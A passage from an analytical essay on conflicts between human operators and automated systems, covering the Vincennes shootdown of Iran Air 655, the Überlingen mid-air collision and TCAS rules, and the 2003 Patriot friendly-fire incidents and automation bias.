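| Route | Inside the airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Not where airliners fly | Controllers had cleared the flight along that airway |

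The military code was probably real but came from another aircraft. The identification supervisor was querying transponders from a separate console and had to set by hand the distance at which it accepted replies. According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected the Airbus as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The Airbus moved towards the ship, but the console was still set to accept replies from near the runway. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals much further than normal, so the console could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Aegis itself never attached a military code to the track.

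The F-14 identification had less independent support than it appeared to. By the end, several operators believed the aircraft was an F-14, the large screens showed it as one, and Admiral Less had agreed to shoot it down. But Less had no usable live data link and was relying on what the Vincennes told him. A few operators later recalled seeing the military code themselves. Most of the others first got the identification from one announcement over a crowded internal voice circuit, so their agreement was not additional evidence.

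The crew's version reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially told the public the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor.

The mistake about the route had a simpler cause. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of Rogers's air-defence adviser showed it as a single line, slightly out of place. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centre, so he found it odd that this aircraft was three or four miles off.

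Meanwhile, the ship was broadcasting the correct altitude in its radio warnings to the aircraft. One of the first warnings gave 4,000 feet, and later ones gave 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Anyone who compared them would have known that the aircraft was climbing, at least until the last minute or so.

### The information outside the ship

The best outside cue was a radio call on an air traffic control frequency. About two minutes after take-off, the pilots reported leaving 3,500 feet for 14,000 along the airway, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, which summarises the ICAO report. A listener on the Vincennes would have learned the aircraft's identity, route and intended height about five minutes before Rogers fired. A radar operator had also established that the track was a single aircraft, so a fighter was unlikely to be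 hiding beside the airliner.

The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported ICAO's finding that the Vincennes could not hear the airliner's conversations with controllers. Fogarty noted that American ships had few VHF radios, which made it hard to monitor the civil distress frequency and talk to controllers at the same time.

The crew tried to get the same information by radio. Aviation Safety Network counts seven challenges on the military distress frequency, which the airliner could not receive, and three on the civil one. The military broadcasts addressed an "Iranian aircraft", "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The civil ones gave an unknown aircraft's course and speed, so the pilots had to work out whether it was theirs. ICAO found that only one challenge was specific to the airliner. This was presumably the last one, in which the frigate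 USS Sides quoted code 6760 about a minute before the launch.

Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not monitoring the distress frequency, because they were busy with the climb and two sets of controllers. Crowe called that negligent. Either way, their silence was weak evidence of hostility. An Iranian military patrol aircraft, a P-3, answered the Vincennes's challenge that same morning and said it would keep clear. Obeying a warship could also endanger an airliner. On 8 June a British Airways flight had turned as an American ship directed and immediately had a near miss with another civil aircraft.

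The crew had the airline timetable, and the identification supervisor checked it when the track appeared. Flight 655 was due out at 9:50 but left 27 minutes late. Crowe listed the delay among the circumstances facing Rogers, and ICAO found that the flight normally left close to time. But Iran argued that it was the only flight due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas early that morning, and that it had not yet passed. Iran's reading of the timetable seems better, because if the 9:50 flight had not passed by 10:17, the next aircraft down the airway was quite likely to be that flight.

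The Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Fogarty reports that two of the ship's crew judged the aircraft to be a "Haj flight", the sailors' nickname for the regular service across the Gulf. They said they had told the officer in charge of tactical decisions, who did not recall being told. Another witness described excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft. Fogarty's timeline contains no message passing any of this to the Vincennes, although the Vincennes had just taken tactical command of the Sides.

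The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft to be no threat, but the reasons he gave do not show that he recognised it as an airliner. He said that its course would take it past his ship and that it was emitting no radar. He also considered what an F-14 could do to a ship, and cited precedent. He noted a height of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the P-3. He might have been less relaxed if the aircraft had been heading straight for him, and everyone on the Sides gave evidence after learning what it was. Still, the crew of the Sides, who were not fighting gunboats, heard the same report of an F-14 and read the climb and the civil code correctly.

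### Accurate context that misled

The crew of the Vincennes had plenty of context that Aegis lacked, and most of it was true. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle with American ships on 18 April. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and the P-3 was well placed to guide one. On this occasion, Aegis's picture was more accurate because it didn't include this information.

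The crews' recent experience also suggested a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But crews challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are little evidence of who normally uses a given route. According to the Islamic Republic of Iran, ICAO counted 66 civil flights on this airway over roughly the same month, or about two a day.

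Rogers also had a recent example of the danger of holding fire. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. The Stark had not fired at the approaching jet, and 37 of its sailors died. Commanders then received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision.

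The two disasters give a rough idea of how sure a captain should be before firing. If firing wrongly would kill 290 people and holding fire wrongly would lead to 37 deaths, firing is the better choice only when the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89%. Rogers could not know how many people were on board. A hit on a cruiser might also have killed far more than 37, and a captain has a special duty to his own crew, so a threshold of 70% could be defensible.

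The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether correct information would have kept Rogers from firing. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the errors mattered. He argued that an attacker could send a civil code and fly along an airway, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack.

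Crowe is right that none of these facts proved the aircraft was civil, but he dismisses them one at a time. A captain needs to know how often an attacker would send a civil code, stay in the airway and keep climbing, all on the same approach. That combination must be much rarer than any one of the three alone. Rogers had also shown that evidence could change his decision. He held fire at 20 miles because no fighter radar had been detected, even though this was weak evidence, since F-14s can fly with their radar off and none of the three American ships detected the Airbus's weather radar either.

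### Scenario fulfilment or bad displays

The reports of a descent are the hardest part to explain, because the coordinator's console would have shown the aircraft's altitude increasing. After the hearings closed, a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit a situation they already expect. On this account, the coordinator perceived a dive because he had become certain that he was watching an F-14 attack.

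This may be true, but it is difficult to test because it would account for almost any mistake that made the aircraft look more dangerous. Ding reports that later studies instead attributed the mistakes to a combination of information overload and unwieldy displays. Researchers have since studied this kind of operator error in controlled experiments.

Fogarty also raised the possibility that someone confused range with height. Crist describes the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile. A listener who mistook the range in miles for a height in thousands of feet would get exactly that rate, because an approaching aircraft's range falls by one with every mile. The coordinator recalled the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away, but Aegis showed it at nearly 13,000.

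A supervisor also misremembered the aircraft's height, recalling it as 7,800 feet at the moment of the hit. Fogarty found that this was the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the hit.

The airliner's track number may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides used 4131. Ding summarises a reconstruction by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway, in which Aegis may have automatically adopted 4131. The number 4474 then went to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have got that aircraft's height and speed.

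The tapes give this some support. At 10:22 one operator on the Vincennes called up track number 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner was then doing about 360 knots, and the 445 knots in the ship's later report is suspiciously close to the other aircraft's speed. But five seconds at one console cannot explain why several people reported a descent. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred, on the grounds that two aircraft never shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out someone using the airliner's old number, 4474.

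Before the Navy published its findings, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the crew rather than on Aegis. Ding thinks the account should start earlier, with the design of Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators in combat had to compare altitudes taken at different times and calculate the change themselves. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting lasting a few hours. Ding also faults a design that could change a track's number without alerting the people using that number.

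The official inquiry noticed some of these problems. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so Fogarty recommended an option to display it. He also recommended a query console whose listening distance followed the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Yet Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and his report never mentions RCA. Ding objects that a system can meet its specification even when the specification omits something the crew needs.

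Much of his evidence about the altitude display rests on one engineer's recollection. A congressional audit office criticised the realism of Aegis testing, using interviews from before the shootdown, but its complaint was about the tests, not this display. A better display would have helped only someone who looked at it. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the aircraft's height on a console in front of him and did not check it, because he trusted the men giving the reports. He might not have read an arrow on that console either. Rogers would have been more likely to see one on the large screen he was already watching for the gunboats.

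## The Überlingen mid-air collision of 2002 and the rule that followed

On 1 July 2002, near the German town of Überlingen, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard hit a Boeing 757 freighter carrying two pilots, and all 71 died. The Tupolev's crew had followed a controller's instruction instead of the correct one from their collision-avoidance system. In the Vincennes case, by contrast, a controller's radio traffic could have saved an airliner.

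The machine was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry as a last defence against collision. It keeps a human in the loop because it only issues advice, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped to develop, locates nearby aircraft. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to their transponders. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply contains the other aircraft's height.

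TCAS then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. On a collision course, this is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reproduces the data stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The distance to the 757 fell from 11.97 to 7.11 nautical miles in 24 seconds, or about 0.2 miles a second. At that rate the aircraft were 35 seconds from meeting, the threshold at cruising height for a resolution advisory, which is a command such as "climb, climb". Fourteen seconds earlier, both crews had received a traffic advisory, which only warns pilots that another aircraft is near.

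TCAS projects both a climb and a descent and picks whichever gives more separation. The projections assume that the pilots take five seconds to react and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The two aircraft's units compare choices over a data link, and if both have picked the same direction, one switches. Over Überlingen, responses with that delay and speed would have moved each aircraft about 700 feet, in opposite directions. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter for the BFU and found that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

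### The night of 1 July

The control centre in Zurich was responsible for this stretch of German airspace. Only one controller was on duty there because his colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15 (all times are UTC, two hours behind local time). Management had tolerated this arrangement for years. When the colleague left, neither controller knew that a delayed Airbus would need guiding into Friedrichshafen, which the remaining controller had to do from a second workstation on another frequency.

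Technicians' work on the centre's computers that night disabled the on-screen warning of aircraft getting too close, and the notice about the work did not say so explicitly. An audible warning still went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

The neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe noticed the danger much earlier, when its own warning went off at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. Staff there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The technicians had switched off Zurich's main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The Zurich controller had tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on the backup, which took up much of his attention. The main system was working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told him, and he did not answer the three calls from Karlsruhe that it recorded after that.

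Staff at Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing 757 | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
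| 21:34:56 | Advisory to climb; crew starts to descend | Advisory to descend; crew obeys about two seconds later | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:35:03 | Crew acknowledges the repeated instruction | Descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | Advisory to climb faster | | |
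| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. When the advisory sounded, the copilot pointed out that it said to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, but the controller's second instruction ended the discussion. The controller then told them the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but according to Flight International it was at about ten o'clock. The navigator said it would pass beneath them, which was a good reason to stop descending.

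The controller could not see what TCAS had advised. The equipment could send its advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that link. His radar picture also refreshed only every 12 seconds, while TCAS updated every second.

The controller's instruction was late, but it might have worked if the 757 had stayed level. The Tupolev had dropped about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed that far below the 757. The TCAS plan would have worked too. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The 757's pilots were on the same frequency and could have heard the instructions to the Tupolev, but the Tupolev's crew could not have heard about the 757's descent until 13 seconds before the collision.

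The crew had the authority and the means to follow the controller's instruction, which reached them before the TCAS advisory, but they were wrong to use it to override TCAS. The instruction gave them a second opinion but little new evidence because, as far as the record shows, the controller was working from the positions of the same two aircraft, which TCAS measured more often.

### Why TCAS did not change its advice

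TCAS could reverse an advisory when a situation got worse, and a reversal would have told the Tupolev to descend and the 757 to climb. Both crews would presumably have complied, since the Tupolev was already descending and the 757's crew was already following TCAS. According to Kuchar and Drumm, no reversal came because only the Tupolev's unit, which had priority, could start one, and its projections assumed that the crew was obeying the climb advisory. On that assumption, the projected separation was adequate until the last few seconds. The unit was recording the Tupolev's descent all along, but this part of the software did not use that data.

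Giving the 757 priority would probably not have helped. The software also required at least 100 feet of vertical separation before a reversal, and the aircraft stayed closer than that as they descended together.

European researchers had developed a correction before the accident. It checks whether an aircraft is moving as advised, and a later version removes the 100-foot requirement. Lincoln Laboratory tested the change in simulated encounters where one crew did not follow its advisory. Where the change made a difference, it increased the separation in 92% of cases. It prevented a near-collision in 22% and caused one in 2%. The correction later became part of TCAS.

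### The Japanese near-collision and the new rule

A similar conflict had nearly caused a much deadlier accident on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard converged over Japan. A trainee controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but gave the flight number of the other aircraft, a Boeing 747. The 747's crew began descending and continued after TCAS advised a climb. The DC-10's crew also descended, as its own TCAS advised. The 747's captain then saw the DC-10 and dived beneath it, injuring about 100 people but killing nobody.

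In both cases, one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The Japanese controller's instruction was a mistake, whereas the Zurich controller's was a reasonable plan that came too late. The 747's captain was also flying in daylight and could judge the other aircraft's path by eye. The Überlingen collision happened on a dark night, and Flight International reported the BFU's view that the crews probably saw each other only in the final seconds.

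The Tupolev's crew had contradictory rules, so it would be unfair to say that they simply broke them. One text from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. Another described TCAS as an aid and left pilots full authority to choose how to resolve a traffic conflict. European guidance from 1998 gave the advisory priority over the controller's instructions, but the Tupolev's own operations manual called lookout and the controller's instructions the most important tools and described TCAS as an addition. BFU listed these contradictions among the causes of the accident.

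After the collision, ICAO required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when a controller told them to do something else. According to OPSGROUP, an aviation information service, the exception is when the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling. In American practice, a crew may also decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it.

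The main reasons to put TCAS ahead of the controller are that it has fresher data and coordinates both aircraft. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of European traffic in which the risk of a near-collision was about 2% of the risk without TCAS when both crews responded properly, and 23% when one crew did not respond. A pilot who makes an independent decision therefore also weakens the protection of the people in the other aircraft.

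The exceptions fit the idea that people should override a machine when they know something it doesn't. TCAS cannot detect terrain, storms or aircraft without transponders, and according to Kuchar and Drumm this is a major reason why regulators certified it only to give advice. A pilot who knows there is a mountain ahead has information TCAS lacks, while a controller's instruction based on the same two radar positions mostly adds nothing new. The rule will occasionally be wrong, for example if the controller knows about a glider with no transponder just below, but a pilot with 30 seconds left usually can't find out why the controller disagrees.

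### How often pilots follow the advisories

Lincoln Laboratory monitored traffic around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006 and recorded 1,725 resolution advisories in roughly 200,000 flight hours. When advised to climb, pilots responded as promptly and strongly as the designers of TCAS assumed in only 13% of cases. In 63% they responded in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and in 24% they responded in the opposite direction.

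EUROCONTROL later examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering nine million flight hours. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots followed 38% of advisories and either did not follow or flew opposite to 58%. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

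Some of these pilots were just slow. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. But FlightGlobal reports that compliance with the plain "climb" and "descend" commands never exceeded 30%, no matter how long the advisory lasted.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic advisories, which left their crews with no resolution advisory to follow.

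We can't tell from these rates how many overrides were wrong. EUROCONTROL did not investigate the pilots' reasons, and acknowledged that its study was not well suited to showing whether safety had suffered. Around Boston, many aircraft fly close together in clear weather with the pilots watching each other, and Lincoln Laboratory thought this explained some of the opposite responses. But a pilot who can see the other aircraft still takes a risk by moving opposite to the advisory, because the other crew may be following a coordinated one.

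Pilots also get little feedback that would teach them to comply. Kuchar and Drumm put mid-air collisions at about one per 100 million flight hours, while Boston's traffic produced an advisory every 116 hours. Even if collisions would be fifty times as common without TCAS, fewer than one Boston advisory in 10,000 would prevent a collision. This is a rough estimate, and advisories are about ten times rarer around European airports, but a pilot could still ignore them for a whole career without seeing any harm result.

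One response is to give the pilots less to do. Airbus describes a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly advisories accurately. When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the pilots supervise it, a role known as being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

### What carries over to weapons

Überlingen is a strong argument against overriding TCAS, but a weaker one against overriding an air-defence system. TCAS depends on the other aircraft to answer its queries, report its height truthfully and coordinate manoeuvres. Airliners do this because both crews want to avoid a collision. An attacker has good reason to stay silent or send a false signal, and will not coordinate manoeuvres with the battery it is attacking.

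A needless climb also does far less harm than a needless missile launch. The climb usually burns some fuel and takes an airliner a few hundred feet above its planned height. If that does a millionth of the harm of a collision, pilots should obey an instruction to climb whenever the chance of a collision is above about one in a million. A needless missile can kill everyone aboard an airliner, so a crew has to be far surer of the threat before firing.

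Engineers can also measure how reliable TCAS is. Lincoln Laboratory builds its simulations from thousands of hours of radar recordings and can run a million encounters in about three and a half hours. Civil traffic will probably be much the same next year, so the results should still apply. In war, an enemy changes tactics, partly in response to the defence, so a system's good record against last year's attacks is a less reliable guide to how it will perform in the next attack.

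Air traffic controllers may also have more useful information for a weapon crew than they had for the Tupolev's crew. In the Vincennes case, they knew the aircraft's identity, which the ship's radar could not measure. A military rule that, like the civil one, always ranked the machine above air traffic control would discard that information.

The need to coordinate does apply in war. Suppose two batteries share targets, and an officer at one holds fire because of a telephone call. If the other crew isn't told, they may leave a hostile target alone because they assume the first battery will engage it, or they may fire on a civilian one. The officer's decision could be correct and still fail if it doesn't reach everyone acting on the same plan.

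## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike TCAS, which can only advise a pilot, the American Patriot missile battery can fire without human approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Each time, the software reported an incoming missile, and the people supervising it had a short time to stop the shot.

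### What each mode leaves to the crew

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

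An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot would have been a minor concern during a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army first instructed crews to leave automatic mode off. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each step. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds made the Army trust automatic mode far too much.

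For Patriot crews in 2003, an object's type mattered more than whose it was. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. They therefore had little reason to fire at a track labelled as an aircraft, whereas one labelled as a missile heading for the battery looked hostile almost by definition.

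### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, flying at the published speed and height. Just after it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

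The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. Patriot sent an IFF query and got no reply, probably because a power supply in the Tornado's transponder had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

The battery was querying only Mode 4, an encrypted code. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though loading them would not have helped if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

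The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated. It says that the crew launched the missile, but not whether Patriot was in automatic mode.

Other parts of the coalition had planned the Tornado's mission and its route home, but that information never reached the battery's crew. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, writes that the battery had no data link, so it could not receive identifications from other systems, such as radar aircraft,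 and depended entirely on Mode 4.

It is less clear whether the crew could have used it in time, because the sources disagree about how long they had. The Ministry of Defence gives them about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from when the system labelled the Tornado a missile to when the Tornado was destroyed, but that includes the interceptor's flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, but in a passage about ballistic missiles. The Ministry's figure is probably the best, because its board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. A minute is long enough to ask a question by radio if the neighbouring battery passes it on at once and somebody at headquarters knows the answer.

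Even without outside information, the crew could also have done better by waiting. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting was risky, though, because a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the radar in the meantime. The crew's training had also strongly discouraged waiting. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had not concentrated on false alarms. The American inquiry concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news report.

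### The F/A-18

FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that soon after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had targeted it. The Defense Science Board says the radar was believed to be part of an enemy missile system.

Commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. In principle, this restored human control over firing.

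Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command centre. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported one and judged that it was itself the target. The centre gave an order about the launchers, two missiles were fired, and White died.

Accounts differ on what the track was and what the order meant. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* both report US Central Command's published summary of its investigation. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had spent weeks with the battalion, relies largely on unnamed Army sources for his account of the shootdown itself in *Blue On Blue* (2004).

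| | Central Command's summary | Hawley in 2017 | Riggs's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the track was | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | A false track from radar interference, with nothing behind it | A convincing missile, unlike any earlier false track |
| What the centre ordered | The targeted battery to go to launch status | "Bring your launchers to ready" | The battery to bring its launchers up to operate |
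| Why | To intercept the missile quickly | To prepare, without yet firing | Not stated, though the order set off an automatic launch |

In Hawley's version, the officer at the centre either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Patriot therefore fired an interceptor once a launcher was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and steered to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. If this is right, a person had to act before Patriot could fire, and did so without realising that the action approved the shot.

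These accounts are hard to choose between because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Hawley's own 2007 report follows the Central Command version, in which the software mistook the aircraft for a missile. If that version is right, a call giving the F/A-18's position could have exposed the mistake. If the track was a phantom, the same call would have described a separate object, and Riggs's sources say the screens already showed friendly aircraft in the area. In that case, the crew would have needed to hear that nobody had launched a missile.

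According to Central Command's summary, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". They should have been more careful, because two radars with the same design and software can make the same mistake, and interference could well affect both.

The crew might have caught the error by opening a screen with more data on the track, including its speed. Riggs reports that the missiles launched before anyone could do so. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer at the centre because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, and Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

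### Crews that held fire

Some Patriot crews overruled false missile tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs's team was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when the screens showed an incoming missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. The warning came from outside the room, and Riggs does not explain how the man knew to give it.

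On the night White died, another battery about 100 miles further south was tracking his flight leader's F/A-18. The software changed the track's classification from unknown to ballistic missile, and the officers had orders to launch. They had more time than the battery at the front, and they used it to examine the machine's own measurements of the flight. These helped them decide, correctly, to hold fire.

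The next day, the display at the battery that had shot down White showed fifteen missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed that the fifteen reported missiles were friendly aircraft. Holding fire was a good decision on the night's evidence, but as with the nuclear alarms, we can learn little from it about the crew's ability to tell real missiles from false ones, because Patriot faced no more ballistic missiles after White's death.

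A rule of ignoring missile tracks would have worked badly over the campaign, because nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot crews defended. The crews engaged all nine, and the Defense Science Board counts eight certain successes and one probable one. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

### Undisciplined automation

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people and watched crews train. Hawley traces the shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", automating tasks without enough thought about how that affects the people who remain. Patriot's operators were left with whatever the software could not handle, and nobody had worked out what that was, whether people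 could do it, or how to train them for it.

Army tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but designers did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. Riggs describes a similar failure just before the war, when a battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks and the Army did not tell units in Kuwait. Crews practised routines until they could do them quickly, often with inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

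Hawley's team attributed the result to automation bias, a tendency that psychologists have measured in the laboratory. He has some stake in this explanation, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 without effect. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

The Defense Science Board adds a reason why that trust was poorly suited to Iraq. Patriot's largely automatic procedures made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration. It would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three in ten of its missile labels would have been wrong. If there had been 900 real missiles, the same four errors would have made up less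 than one in 200 of its missile labels. In the actual campaign, two of the eleven American engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

The board also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems did not share tracks as assumed. It recommended giving operators more control. That alone would have done little for the crew that shot down the Tornado. Without better links between systems, they would still have seen only what appeared to be a missile and no transponder reply.

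### Why watching makes people worse at stepping in

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to take over when the automation fails. Someone who only watches loses skill from lack of practice. They also lose track of what the process is doing, because they no longer have to follow it closely. Yet they have to step in when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the systems that least often require human intervention may require the most operator training.

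*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies this research to air defence, citing evidence that even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The United States had up to 40 Patriot batteries in a 30-day campaign, or up to 1,200 battery-days. Two fatal mistakes over 1,200 battery-days is one for every 600. Most crews could have gone through the war without facing a decision like either of these.

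This explanation fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The battalion that shot down White had been seeing false missiles for weeks, so its soldiers were unlikely to have been lulled into trusting the machine. Its commander had angrily demanded an explanation from Raytheon, and the soldiers were trying to work out how to recognise the false missiles. They had learned what false tracks usually looked like, but this one looked different. They had only seconds to decide, and a second battery appeared to confirm the track.

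### Better training, and its limits

Hawley proposed training crews on hard cases until they could judge a track for themselves. This had been difficult in Kuwait because Raytheon's trainer could not make Patriot reproduce the false tracks for practice. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the software's labels. But in a 2006 test of new software, crews missed their training goals and shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

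By then he had begun to doubt the remedy. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a system like Patriot, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. The poor test results do not prove this, because the Army had not lengthened training much and still moved people on before they became expert. His doubt seems justified for alertness, which practice may not improve much. But training can still teach an officer to check a track's speed. It can also teach that "ready" means "fire" in automatic mode, and knowing that might have saved White.

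After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before controllers can approve a shot, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. It led to no losses only because Iraq fired no more missiles toward the batteries. Hawley also opposes requiring human approval for every shot, because a large missile attack would overwhelm the people giving it.

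### The Navy's approach

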